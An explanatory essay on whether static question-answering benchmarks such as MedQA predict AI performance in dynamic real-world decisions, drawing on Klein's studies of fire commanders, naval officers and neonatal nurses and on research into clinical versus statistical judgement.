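# Why Static Question-Answering Benchmarks May Mispredict AI Performance in Dynamic Real-World Decisions

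## What a static benchmark measures and what a changing situation adds

Developers and buyers of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare language models by their scores on standard tests called benchmarks. A common type is the static question-answering benchmark, a fixed set of questions that each include all the information needed to answer them. The score is the share of the model's answers that match an answer key. Many decisions that people might hand to an AI model are different. A hospital doctor or a fire commander, for example, makes a series of decisions with incomplete information while the situation changes. If benchmark scores predicted how well a model makes such decisions, developers and buyers could rely on exam questions, which cost far less to run than trials on real patients or real fires.

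### An exam question as a benchmark item

MedQA, which Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) introduced in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, is a typical static benchmark. Its questions come from medical licensing exams and mock exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, and were all freely available online. The American part has 12,723 questions, of which they randomly set aside 1,273 for testing. To stay within fair-use law, they also deleted one wrong option from each American question, leaving four options and raising the expected score for random guessing from 20% to 25%.

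Scoring requires no judgement, since a program compares the chosen letter with the key. Scores are also precise, with a margin of sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points either way for a model that scores 90% on 1,273 questions. The best system that Jin and colleagues tried in 2020, which combined document search with an early BERT-type language model, reached 36.7% on the American questions. Later models score far higher, but exam sets remain in use. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for language models, includes a set of about 194,000 multiple-choice questions drawn largely from Indian entrance exams.

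One MedQA question describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urinating for three days. He uses condoms with his girlfriend but had unprotected sex once on a recent trip to Cancun. He has type 1 diabetes, controlled with an insulin pump, and his mother has rheumatoid arthritis. His physical examination is normal. His urine contains white blood cells, a sign of inflammation, but a culture grows no bacteria. The candidate must choose the most likely cause from *Chlamydia trachomatis*, lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis. The correct answer is chlamydia, which inflames the urethra and does not grow in an ordinary urine culture. Answering takes medical knowledge and some inference, because the candidate has to recognize that the diabetes and the mother's arthritis are irrelevant.

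### The same patient as a dynamic decision

Suppose the same man walks into a clinic with his girlfriend and says only that he has felt run down since his holiday. He mentions the pain if someone asks about urination, and the night in Cancun if someone asks him when he is alone. If asked about condoms, he says "we always use them", which is true of him and his girlfriend. A urine dipstick test takes minutes, and a culture takes a day or two. The clinician suspects an ordinary bladder infection and starts an antibiotic before anyone has collected urine for the culture.

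Two days later the culture is negative. In the exam question, that result pointed to chlamydia rather than ordinary bacteria, but here it may mean only that the antibiotic killed the bacteria before the sample was taken. The man now has a fever and a swollen testicle. He is eating little and has reduced his insulin, so his blood sugar is rising, and his diabetes, which was a distraction in the exam question, has become the most urgent danger. A better-chosen drug clears the symptoms, but they return three weeks later. Perhaps the drug failed, he stopped taking it early, or his untreated girlfriend infected him again.

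Chlamydia was the right answer throughout. Knowing that would have helped the clinician a good deal but settled only part of the case, because the person who wrote the exam question had already done much of the clinician's work.

| What the exam writer had done | What the clinician must do |
| --- | --- |
| Found the problem: three days of pain on urinating | Discover that urination hurts at all |
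| Selected the relevant facts, with a few distractions | Choose which questions to ask and which tests to order |
| Stopped the clock | Act before the results arrive, or wait while the patient may get worse |
| Offered four options, one of them right | Think of the possibilities, including doing nothing yet |
| Fixed the goal: name the likeliest cause | Balance cure, the diabetes, the girlfriend's health and the patient's privacy |

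Exam writers do this work on purpose, and for good reasons. NBME's *Item-Writing Guide*, a manual from the US National Board of Medical Examiners, says that a knowledgeable candidate should be able to answer a question with the options covered. It also advises that the patients in questions should tell the truth, because doctors judge honesty by cues missing from written text, and that writers should be wary of copying real patients, who tend to have complications irrelevant to the question. Some exams follow one patient through two or three linked questions, but the writer supplies new information that brings every candidate back to the same starting point, so an early mistake doesn't affect later answers.

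The guide also compares three versions of a question about a childhood kidney disorder, given to candidates for the US licensing exam with the same answer options. When the question named the syndrome, 99% of the strongest fifth of candidates and 90% of the weakest fifth answered correctly. When a short case description replaced the name, the figures were 98% and 82%. When a longer description gave more of the findings in raw form, they were 98% and 66%. The gap grew from 9 points to 32, although the patient's condition didn't change during the question and nobody had to order a test. This is only one question, and it was chosen to make a point, but it suggests that ready-made facts can hide differences between candidates that appear when they must sort the facts themselves.

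### Dynamic decisions and natural settings

The distinction between static and dynamic decisions goes back to the American psychologist Ward Edwards. *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making* credits him with three defining characteristics of dynamic decisions in 1962, to which later researchers added the pressure of real time. The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer gave the list its usual form in a paper printed in *The 27th International Applied Military Psychology Symposium* (Collyer, 1992). In his version, reaching the goal takes a series of decisions, each of which limits what is possible later. The situation changes both by itself and because of what the decider does. The decisions also happen in real time, so an otherwise correct choice is wrong if it comes too late.

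Brehmer's example is a fire chief who uses reports from a spotter plane to direct crews fighting forest fires. The chief has to send enough crews for the fire as it will be when they arrive, which is larger than the fire in the report. A hypothetical fire covers 4 hectares and grows by 2 hectares an hour, and the crews need two hours to reach it. A chief who sends enough crews for 4 hectares has judged the present correctly but will have only half the crews needed. When the fire shrinks, the chief also has to work out whether the crews or a drop in the wind caused it. Brehmer observed that pencil-and-paper tests cannot reproduce such a task, because its state at any moment depends partly on what the person taking the test has done so far. Psychologists could study it properly only once computers could simulate the fire.

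*Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the same structure for AI models. At round *t* the model has a history *h*<sub>t</sub> = (*o*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, *o*<sub>2</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>, …, *o*<sub>t</sub>), where each *o* is an observation and each *a* an action. The model uses that history to choose an action *a*<sub>t</sub>, and the environment returns the next observation. A static question is the special case with a single round, in which the model receives one observation, gives one answer and has no consequences to deal with.

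An AI model that works through many rounds in this way, taking actions through tools and seeing the results before it continues, is an agent. It needs a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs its actions. In the clinic case, the harness would determine whether the model could order a culture, whether it still had the first day's notes on the third day, and whether anything prompted it to check the patient again overnight. A field result therefore depends on both the model and the harness, while an exam score depends almost entirely on the model, so some of the difference between the two may come from the software.

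Real workplaces add difficulties that Brehmer's definition leaves out. Naturalistic decision making is the research tradition that studies how experienced people decide in real settings with time pressure, uncertainty and high stakes; Gary Klein's account of experts who recognise a situation as typical and act on the first workable plan comes from it. Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly opened the tradition's founding volume, *Decision Making in Action* (1993), by Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, with eight features of such settings:

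1. Ill-structured problems. The decider has to work out what is going on, and sometimes has to notice that there is a decision to make.
2. Uncertain, dynamic environments. Information is partial or ambiguous, an opponent may have planted some of it, and it goes out of date.
3. Shifting, ill-defined or competing goals. A fire commander may begin by saving a building and end by saving the people in it.
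4. Action and feedback loops. Doctors often treat partly in order to find out, since the response to a drug helps to identify the disease.
5. Time stress, which tires people and pushes them towards simpler reasoning.
6. High stakes for the people involved.
7. Multiple players, who may not share one understanding of the situation.
8. Organisational goals and norms, such as standing procedures, which may differ from what the individual would prefer.

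Orasanu and Connolly did not expect all eight to be severe in any one setting. They complained that decision research had concentrated on the "decision event", the moment when one person weighs a known set of alternatives and picks the best. In one of their cases, that moment is only a small part of the trouble. A banker suffers attacks of blinding pain in the left side of his face. An emergency physician suspects stress, a dentist replaces two fillings, and a root-canal specialist treats a third tooth. After months of this, a neurologist recognises trigeminal neuralgia, a nerve disorder, within five minutes. The neurologist's task was close to an exam question, but the others had failed earlier in how they framed the problem and where they sent the banker next.

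Only some of the eight features concern change over time. A situation that hardly changes can still involve high stakes, several players and an organisation's rules, so a test that only adds interaction to an exam question will miss part of what makes a real setting hard.

### Level errors and rank errors

In the study of human testing, predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts performance on the task of interest, and construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. MedQA could lack construct validity if a model had seen the questions, which were on the public web, during its training, because the score would then reflect memory as well as medical reasoning. Yue and colleagues regard this kind of contamination as a general weakness of widely used fixed tests. A test can also measure what its makers intended, such as medical knowledge, and still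 forecast job performance poorly because the job also requires other things.

A forecast based on a test can be wrong about how well a system will do (a level error) or about which system will do better (a rank error). The table gives invented scores, in per cent, for three models on a benchmark and in two imaginary fields of use.

| Model | Benchmark | Field 1 | Field 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
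| A | 95 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 90 | 50 | 60 |
| C | 85 | 40 | 50 |

In field 1, the benchmark ranks the models correctly but overstates the performance of every one, by 40 points on average. This error can be corrected. Every field score equals twice the benchmark score minus 130, so anyone who knew that rule could forecast the field scores exactly. In field 2, the average overstatement is again 40 points, but the ranking is also wrong. Model A scores highest on the benchmark and lowest in the field, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.5, compared with 1 in field 1. No fixed rule that gives higher forecasts for higher benchmark scores can correct this ranking.

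Which error matters more depends on the decision. A hospital that has already decided to buy one of the three needs to know their order, while a regulator deciding whether any of them is safe enough needs to know their level of performance. Levels are also harder to compare, because treating 60% of patients well is not equivalent to answering 60% of questions correctly.

*Correlation of Simulation Examination to Written Test Scores* gives a real example of a level error among human trainees. Students of advanced cardiac life support, the emergency treatment of cardiac arrest, averaged 93.6% on written tests but 81.3% when managing simulated emergencies. The correlation between the two scores was 0.48, so the written tests preserved some of the students' order in the simulations but lost much of it.

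Written tests can also forecast well. *The GP tests of competence assessment* compared three tests of British general practitioners with official recommendations on their fitness to practise. Better scores went with less serious recommendations, giving correlations of −0.55 for a written knowledge test, −0.68 for a practical exam and −0.70 for simulated consultations. Statistically, the three tests predicted the recommendations equally well. The simulated consultations added some predictive information, with a correlation of −0.33 remaining after the researchers controlled for the other two tests. Such correlations deserve less weight when officials see the test results before deciding.

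*The Relationship between In-Training Examinations and Simulation Assessments* reports no significant link between the written and simulation scores of trainee emergency doctors, but the samples were small. Only 14 trainees had four years of complete scores, which is too few to show whether a link exists. The strongest correlation between their written and simulation scores was 0.73, and even that could easily have arisen by chance.

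Noise in the field measure can also make an exam look like a worse predictor than it is. The observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. Suppose the true correlation is 0.7, the exam's reliability is 0.9, and the field measure's is 0.4 because it rests on a handful of messy cases. The observed correlation will be about 0.42.

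A static test can also understate a model's ability, because it takes away things that a decision-maker in the field would have, such as the chance to order the one test that would settle the matter, or to notice an early mistake and correct it. Yue and colleagues gave 52 hard mathematics problems to six models released in 2025: Grok-4.1-fast, Gemini-3-flash, GPT-5-mini, Kimi-k2, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3-max. In one condition, a model made repeated independent attempts at a full solution. In the other, it used roughly the same amount of text on a dialogue in which it could ask a judge whether an intermediate step was true. The models did better in the dialogue. Part of that gain came from the judge's help, since the judge had the solution. But colleagues, instruments and test results also provide help in real work, and a one-shot score doesn't measure how well a model uses it.

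### Two views of what the scores mean

On one view, static scores reflect a general ability that is also useful in changing situations. A model that answers hard medical questions must know a great deal and combine it correctly, which should also help it decide what to ask a patient and how to interpret the reply. The British doctors' results fit this view, and correlations between different tests across AI models are also relevant. The view can be right even if static scores mispredict how well each model performs by a wide margin, as long as they rank the models in roughly the right order.

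The opposing view is that interaction demands abilities that static tests don't measure. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that well-known benchmarks consist of static question sets, while military commanders decide under uncertainty against an enemy who hides his intentions. CSIS would rather judge a model as an army judges a junior staff officer, by how it interprets a commander's intent and handles ambiguity. The argument is plausible, but CSIS gives no scores for the same models on both kinds of task. Brehmer's review comes closer to evidence, citing studies of people who ran simulated towns or development projects, which found few stable correlations between their success and their intelligence test scores. Brehmer acknowledged that unreliable measures of success may explain part of this, but doubted that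 they explained all of it.

In 2025, Stanford AI Lab researchers tested fifteen language models, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, on psychiatric questions written by clinicians. The models did well on diagnosis and treatment, which resemble exam questions, but much worse on documentation and triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Models with extra training on mental-health questions, which had raised their MedQA scores, did not consistently beat the general models they came from. This is the kind of ranking error the second view predicts. Yet every question was itself static, with five options and no time limit. Ambiguity was enough to lower the scores without any change in the situation, and where clinicians themselves disagree about the best answer, even a perfect model would score below 100%.

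## Field studies of experts in fires, hospitals and military command

A multiple-choice question tests the last step of a decision, in which someone compares known options and picks one. In 1985 the US Army Research Institute commissioned Klein Associates, a psychology company, to study how highly experienced people decide when they have very little time. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) chose to study fire commanders, the officers who direct crews and equipment at a fire. In most cases the commanders compared no options at all, although the researchers had expected time pressure to limit them to comparing two.

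### Interviews with fire commanders

Seven of the ten fire departments the researchers approached took part. The 26 officers had an average of 23 years' experience, and all had at least 12. The researchers rode along on a few calls, but serious fires were too rare to justify keeping observers on standby, so they relied instead on the officers' memories of 32 incidents: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. Nineteen had happened within the past year and four more than five years earlier. All 32 were unusual or demanding, because the researchers wanted cases in which command mattered more than procedure.

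The interviews were loosely based on the critical incident technique, which the psychologist John Flanagan described in 1954. In this technique, people recount one event in detail instead of explaining how they work in general. Each interview took about two hours. The officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then arranged it on a timeline and went back over each decision, asking what information the officer had, what the goal was, which other options came to mind, how long the choice took and where a less experienced officer might have gone wrong. Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, describes the mature form of this interview, the critical decision method. The mature form also includes hypothetical questions, such as whether the officer would have acted differently if one key feature of the situation had changed.

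The unit of analysis was the decision point, a moment when the officer could have acted differently. Officers rarely noticed such moments. In his talk *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, Klein (1995) recalled an officer who insisted that he never made decisions. Klein asked why he had taken his hoses into a burning house when he could have worked from outside. The officer replied that he obviously had to go in, because spraying from outside would have driven the fire deeper into the house. He had considered the fire, the building and the distance to neighbouring buildings without feeling that he had a choice.

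The researchers therefore had to look for the alternatives themselves. If an officer could not name one, they asked what a novice might be foolish enough to try, and sometimes they suggested one. They identified 156 decision points, about five per incident. The table combines the researchers' counts of how the commanders chose an action with the researchers' estimates of how long the choice took.

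| How the commander settled on an action | Decisions | Under 1 minute | 1–2 minutes | 2–5 minutes | Over 5 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognised a familiar kind of situation | 127 | 114 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Compared two or more options | 18 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Devised a new option | 11 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 156 | 122 | 15 | 10 | 9 |

Recognition accounted for 81% of the decisions and comparison for under 12%. Klein and colleagues also had a category for choosing among options that somebody else supplied, as a multiple-choice question requires, but no decisions fell into it.

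Even when commanders compared options, the comparisons were simple. One chief had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away. He could send the firefighter up the remaining side rails or fetch a ladder, and he chose the ladder because it was safer. No commander rated several options on several criteria, as textbooks on decision analysis recommend.

Commanders seldom recognized a situation by remembering one particular fire; such a memory guided the decision in only three cases. In one, a commander saw a billboard above a burning apartment building, remembered another billboard that had fallen off a roof, and had the crowd moved back. In the other cases, commanders seem to have merged hundreds of earlier fires into a general type, which the researchers called a prototype.

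The times in the table are easy to misread, because the researchers coded answers such as "immediately" as under a minute and timed only the choice of action. They conceded afterwards that working out what was happening was often the more important part. If a commander spent ten minutes finding out where a fire was and two seconds deciding what to do about it, they would count only the two seconds.

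Officers compared options much more often in one fire that was unlike any they had fought. In midwinter an oil tank ruptured at a pumping station and the oil caught fire, with flames more than 50 feet high. The firefighters came from six small towns and had no water on the site and little foam. The researchers counted this week-long fire as three incidents with 22 decision points. The officers compared options at eight of them (36%), versus 10 of 134 (7%) in all the other incidents. They achieved little in the first two days and spent the third planning. They finally contained the fire after bringing in consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw at once what to do.

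Years of service evidently didn't help much with an unfamiliar kind of fire. But the pumping-station officers also had more time and nearly always deliberated as a group, so inexperience may explain only part of the difference. Klein later proposed that recognition suits experienced people facing short deadlines, shifting conditions and vague goals, while comparison suits novices, people who must justify a choice to others, and problems that require a lot of calculation.

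### The recognition-primed decision model

The researchers used these interviews to build the recognition-primed decision model. According to *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, a short statement on Gary Klein's website, the model's central claim is that experience lets people produce a plausible option as the first one they consider. Klein (1997) set out a fuller version in *Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance*.

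1. The expert compares the situation with familiar types.
2. A match brings four things with it: the cues worth watching, an expectation of what will happen next, the goals that make sense, and a typical action.
3. In a straightforward case, the expert takes that action at once.
4. If the action might not suit the circumstances, the expert imagines carrying it out. Klein calls this mental simulation. If the expert foresees a problem, he or she adjusts the action, or drops it and tries the next most typical one.
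5. If events violate an expectation, the expert doubts the match itself. He or she looks for a type that fits the facts better, or builds a story that would explain them, and starts again from the new assessment.

Because experts consider options one at a time, they can act as soon as one seems good enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, as opposed to looking for the best option. Klein and colleagues thought Simon had not explained how people find a workable option without first listing many, and they offered recognition as the explanation.

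The appendix to the 1988 report describes a fire that illustrates the steps. One evening in December 1981, someone reported a fire in the basement of an apartment complex. The captain arrived about five minutes later, saw no smoke or flames from the street and recognised the type of building, which was four-storey brick. He went round to the basement and found the fire in the clothes chute, a metal duct in a wooden casing that ran to the top floor.

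He knew from the match that he should attack the fire from above, as firefighters do when a fire is climbing a shaft. He assumed the caller had noticed it early, and he knew his crew had come quickly, so he expected the fire to still be low in the building. He aimed to put it out by attacking from the second floor, and he did not consider evacuating the residents.

His expectation then proved wrong several times. The first crew reported that the fire had already passed the first floor. He sent another hose to the second floor, and about a minute later heard that the fire had passed that floor too. He ordered a third hose to the third floor and got the same report. Then he walked round to the front and saw flames rolling along the ceiling of the fourth-floor landing.

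He worked out that the fire had gone up the chute, hit the top-floor ceiling and spread along the hallway. Saving the residents became the main goal, and the front staircase, which had not mattered before, became their way out. He called for more crews, who protected the stairs and pushed the fire back down the hallway. They got about twenty people out and contained the fire in about an hour.

The researchers acknowledged that the captain's first size-up was wrong because it was incomplete. He would probably have passed a written test, because he knew how to fight a fire in a shaft. He misjudged how far the fire had climbed, which a test question would have had to include. Klein and colleagues made the same point about a simpler rule. Everyone knows that crews should leave when a roof is about to collapse, but it takes skill to recognise when that is about to happen.

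Mental simulation played a larger part in another rescue. A semi-conscious woman lay face down across the metal bars of a sign above a motorway. In less than a minute, the lieutenant in charge considered three pieces of equipment. He first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens at the front, and when he imagined turning her over he saw that this would endanger both her and his crew. A second type of strap had the same drawback, and he couldn't think of a simple enough way to adapt it. He then thought of a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to ladders and which his crew could fasten from behind.

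The lieutenant's crew attached the belt, and when the woman began to slip, they guided her down towards a ladder. The belt was sized to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, so she slid through it, but the firefighters on the ladder caught her. Afterwards the lieutenant realised that a rope tied to her wrists would have worked. He had found a problem with each standard device by imagining its use, but that method could not reveal a fault he hadn't imagined or an option he hadn't thought of.

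### Situation awareness

Most of the skill in these accounts lies in understanding the situation. Klein and colleagues called this understanding "situational awareness" and recorded it with a checklist of items such as smoke, building materials, weather, danger to life and available crews. They counted a change in this understanding only when new information altered the commander's goals. Most incidents had three to five such changes.

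In 1995 the psychologist Mica Endsley gave the best-known definition of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. *Aviation Decision Making and Situation Awareness Study*, a review for the US Army by Roth, Devorah Klein and Ernst (2021), describes a flight that illustrates all three. An air mission commander was bringing soldiers by helicopter to capture a man in a house. Three minutes away, he saw a wall around the house that had not been in the images he studied before take-off. He knew that the soldiers had no ladders, so the wall would delay them. If he landed outside it, as was standard, the man and anyone guarding him would have time to react.

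The commander could have noticed the wall without realising that it would cause a delay, or foreseen the delay without foreseeing the reaction. Endsley measures situation awareness by stopping a simulation partway through and asking participants what is happening and what will happen next. Roth and colleagues consider the measures that grew out of this research the best documented and most widely used of those they reviewed.

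### Early signs of infection in newborn babies

Experts cannot always explain how they assess a situation. Klein's 1993 review describes a study by Beth Crandall and Roberta Calderwood of nurses who cared for premature babies weighing only a few pounds. Babies this small can die from an infection if they don't get antibiotics early. The nurses could often tell that a baby was developing an infection before blood tests detected it, but when asked how, they said it was experience or intuition.

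Crandall and Calderwood asked the nurses about particular babies. In these interviews, the nurses described the signs they relied on, some of which had never appeared in the medical or nursing literature. The head of the unit then asked Crandall to teach these signs to her staff, including the nurses who had described them.

Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used similar methods to study necrotizing enterocolitis, a life-threatening bowel disease of low-birth-weight babies. The nurses' accounts again contained knowledge missing from current nursing texts.

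People who write exam questions and answer keys from the published literature will leave out whatever experts know but nobody has written down. A student, or an AI model trained on text, could therefore get full marks and still fail to notice that a baby is sick. Once researchers have described a sign in print, it can go into the next exam, but recognising it in a real baby is a further skill.

The interviews don't establish how accurate the signs are, because stories of infections that nurses caught early don't show how often the same signs appear in healthy babies. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 babies develop an infection, and that a certain sign appears in 80% of the infected babies and 20% of the others. The sign would correctly flag 40 babies, giving the nurses 40 true and memorable stories to tell, but it would also wrongly flag 190, so only about one alarm in six would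 be right.

### Naval officers and two Iranian jets

The naval researchers studied officers who use the AEGIS air-defence system to protect US Navy cruisers. In *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993) explain that the practical aim was to work out which decisions and cues training and displays should be designed to support. In 1996 George Kaempf, Gary Klein, Marvin Thordsen and Steve Wolf published an analysis of interviews about incidents, most of which were real encounters with possibly hostile forces.

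Klein's 1997 review reports their figures separately for diagnosing a situation and choosing an action. In 87% of 103 diagnoses, the officers matched the features of the situation to a known category. In 12% they built a story to explain the evidence, such as that an aircraft on an erratic course was a lost helicopter looking for its carrier. Of the 78 choices of action the researchers examined, officers made 78% without deliberate evaluation, 18% after imagining how the action would turn out, and only 4%, or about three decisions, by comparing options.

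The stories were rare but sometimes decided the outcome. In 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, an American cruiser was escorting an unarmed flagship through the Persian Gulf. Two Iranian F-4 fighters took off and began to circle, coming closer each time. The leading jet then locked its fire-control radar onto one of the ships, the usual step before launching a missile. The American commander would have been justified in shooting.

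He tried to imagine that the pilots meant to attack, but that didn't fit what he saw. Attackers would be unlikely to fly in plain view and reveal themselves with their radars. The Iranians also had trouble maintaining those radars and normally used them as little as possible, yet these pilots left them on even while flying away from the ships. Harassment explained everything he saw. He broke the radar lock, sent radio warnings, told his crew which signs would indicate a missile launch and decided how close the jets could come before he would engage them. The jets eventually flew off.

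The commander compared two explanations, and once he had settled on harassment, the response was fairly obvious. The low figures for comparison in the fireground and naval studies therefore mean only that experts seldom report weighing one action against another. Experts may still weigh alternative explanations and reason a good deal about what is going on.

### Data-frame theory

The recognition-primed model barely covers how people arrive at an explanation and when they give it up. Klein and several colleagues addressed this in the mid-2000s with data-frame theory, which describes sensemaking, the effort to understand events. A frame is an explanation that ties facts together, such as a story, a map or a plan. A few striking facts bring a frame to mind, and the frame then guides what the person looks for and notices. People need a frame to know what counts as data, so they don't collect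 all the data before interpreting it.

When new information arrives, a person can extend the frame to include it, question the frame, keep the frame by explaining the information away, compare rival frames, or adopt a new one. Klein and his colleagues held that novices reason the same way as experts but have fewer and poorer frames.

A plastics factory fire in the 1988 study fits the theory well. The commander saw smoke at the front, took it for a simple fire and aimed his hoses at the source. If he was right, the smoke should have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. It didn't, so he questioned the frame and concluded that the fire was further inside. He could learn this from the unchanged smoke only because he knew how it should have changed. He sent firefighters onto the roof, and they reported that one part felt spongy. Inexperienced people find all roofs spongy, so he went up to check,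 agreed with the firefighters and ordered everyone off. He now believed that the fire was bigger than he had thought and probably right beneath them.

The captain at the clothes chute was slower to change his mind. Each report that the fire had passed another floor contradicted his plan, but it also fit the same kind of fire higher up. He kept his frame, placing the fire one floor higher each time, and gave it up only when he saw flames at the front of the building.

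Fixation means keeping an explanation after new evidence contradicts it. Klein's 1995 talk reports on 25 decisions labelled as poor in his database. Most resulted from inexperience and some from a lack of timely information. In others, the decision-maker had all the necessary information but explained away each clue in turn.

Explaining away a clue is not always a mistake. The cruiser commander explained away the radar lock, and the jets flew off. If the jets had fired, investigators could have described the same reasoning as fixation. Data-frame theory describes what people do with evidence but doesn't specify how much contrary evidence should make them abandon a frame. Designers of a test for fixation have to set that standard themselves, for example by building a scenario in which the first explanation is reasonable at the start but clearly untenable by a known point.

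### Memory and inference in the interviews

The officers recalled the events from memory, and the researchers then wrote them up. Klein and colleagues described some fires twice, briefly in their discussion and more fully in an appendix, and the two versions sometimes differ. In the discussion of the clothes-chute fire, the captain sends a hose to the second floor. In the appendix, he intends to send it there but tells no one, and the lieutenant takes the first hose to the first floor on his own initiative. The shorter version leaves out this misunderstanding, so the account reads as a series of judgements by one man.

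In another case, a captain noticed that a house was unusually hot and unusually quiet, and that his water was having no effect. He ordered his crew out. According to the discussion, the floor collapsed within a minute of their leaving, and the fire turned out to have been in the basement. In the appendix's fuller account, the captain stayed behind to look for a man he believed was missing, although he had earlier sent that man outside for a break, and jumped from a window as the floor of the next room fell. He was describing the fire ten years later. His sense of danger may have been as good as the shorter version suggests, but there was also confusion during the incident, which a summary can easily leave out.

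The counts also depend on judgement. The researchers said they identified decision points largely by inference, and they did not formally measure whether two people would code the same interview in the same way. Their table has 18 decisions in which commanders compared options, but their discussion mentions 16. More importantly, a point is hardly a decision for an expert if the only alternative was something a foolish novice might try, and including such points raises the share of decisions attributed to recognition. But this could not reverse the result. Even if half of the 127 recognition decisions were discarded, comparison would account for only about 20% of the remainder.

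A more fundamental objection is that people may not know how they decide. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often cannot report what influenced them, citing experiments in which participants were unaware that certain stimuli had affected their responses. A commander who unknowingly weighed two options in a second would sincerely tell an interviewer that there had been only one.

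Klein and colleagues answered several of these objections. They argued that people remember unusual events at work better than routine ones, and that later research had refuted the strong version of Nisbett and Wilson's claim. They had asked officers to recreate what they saw, heard and thought at a given moment, rather than simply asking why they acted, which invites speculation. They also steered the interviews towards rules and comparisons, and looked for other descriptions only when officers could give neither. The officers firmly denied having considered the options put to them, so they were probably not trying to please the interviewers. Hard cases should, if anything, have involved more deliberation than ordinary ones.

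These are good answers to the charge that the researchers heard what they wanted to hear, particularly since they had expected something else. They are weaker against the objection that the experts may have compared options without realizing it. Klein and colleagues presented the interviews as a way of generating hypotheses rather than as firm evidence for the model.

Some later studies relied less on memory. Klein's 1997 review cites one in which researchers questioned electronic-warfare technicians during a simulated task and classed only two of 38 decisions as comparisons between options. According to the same review, Pascual and Henderson also found that recognition was common when they studied British military command staff in controlled simulations for the Defence Research Agency.

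### Cameras on the commanders' helmets

In a study of British fire and rescue services published in 2015, Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey recorded real emergencies with cameras fitted to incident commanders' helmets. According to Cardiff University's *Improving decision-making in the emergency services*, nobody had done this before. The commanders relied on instinct and on their experience of similar incidents, and did not follow the decision-making model that British services officially used.

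The video evidence is important support for the fireground study because it comes from another country and another research group, and because a recording preserves the order of events. By contrast, Klein was an author of both the fireground and the naval studies, and Militello also worked at his company. Video can show that a commander acted soon after arriving, but not whether he or she thought of a second option.

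Klein and colleagues thought that training people to compare options could be counterproductive under time pressure, and wanted training to build experience and the ability to notice cues. The British researchers, Cohen-Hatton and Honey, made a similar observation but treated the reliance on intuition as a bias. They designed a remedy called decision controls, a quick mental checklist of goals, expected consequences, and risks against benefits. They tested it in virtual reality, in burning buildings due for demolition and on mock fire grounds. Compared with commanders who had traditional training, those trained in the checklist showed better situation awareness, planned more explicitly and shared their goals with colleagues more.

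Klein's 1997 review cites a 1994 study by Driskell, Salas and Hall that seems to point the other way. Experienced naval officers did worse after training to scan every relevant item systematically and review it all before deciding than when they could look only at what they needed, in any order. The two findings are compatible if a brief check on goals and consequences takes little time while a complete review takes much longer. But the benefits Cardiff University reports in Britain concern how commanders thought and communicated, and don't show that more people survived or that fires went out sooner.

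Most of the field research has the same gap. Klein and colleagues stated that they were interested in how the commanders made decisions, not whether the decisions were correct, and they found some errors of judgement among the cases. Officers qualified for the study through long service and high rank, neither of which guarantees good decisions. Outcomes are also an unreliable guide. The woman on the sign survived a badly chosen belt because a ladder happened to be below her, and Klein wrote that nobody could say whether the cruiser commander was right to hold his fire.

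Klein's 1997 review describes a chess experiment that tested the model's central claim against an outside standard. Sixteen players, some mediocre and some very strong, thought aloud over four positions that grandmasters had already analysed. The grandmasters had judged 20 of the 124 legal moves (about 16%) worth playing. Of the 64 moves the players thought of first, 41 (64%) were on the grandmasters' list. Random legal moves are an easy standard to beat, but the result does show that a practised player's first idea is usually reasonable. The experiment does not show how well experts assess an uncertain situation, because chess players see the whole board and the position does not change while they think.

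## Laboratory and outcome studies of human experts

The field studies of commanders and nurses show how experienced people decide, but few measured how often those people were right. Psychologists in another tradition had been checking experts' judgements against outcomes since the 1950s, and their results were much less favourable to the experts. Other researchers put people in charge of simulated fires and supply chains, where they could record every order and its consequences. Medical educators compared doctors' exam scores with their later work.

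### Clinical judgement against statistical formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The forecasts covered outcomes such as students' academic success or patients' violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, yet they were more accurate in almost every study, as Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). In 2000 William Grove and colleagues analysed 136 such comparisons, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63, the clinicians in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

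In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, using a pool of 861 patients with known diagnoses. For each clinician, he then built a formula that imitated the clinician's judgements using the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula used only information the clinician also had, but it gave the same answer every time for the same profile, which people often don't. This suggests that inconsistency is one reason for the clinicians' errors.

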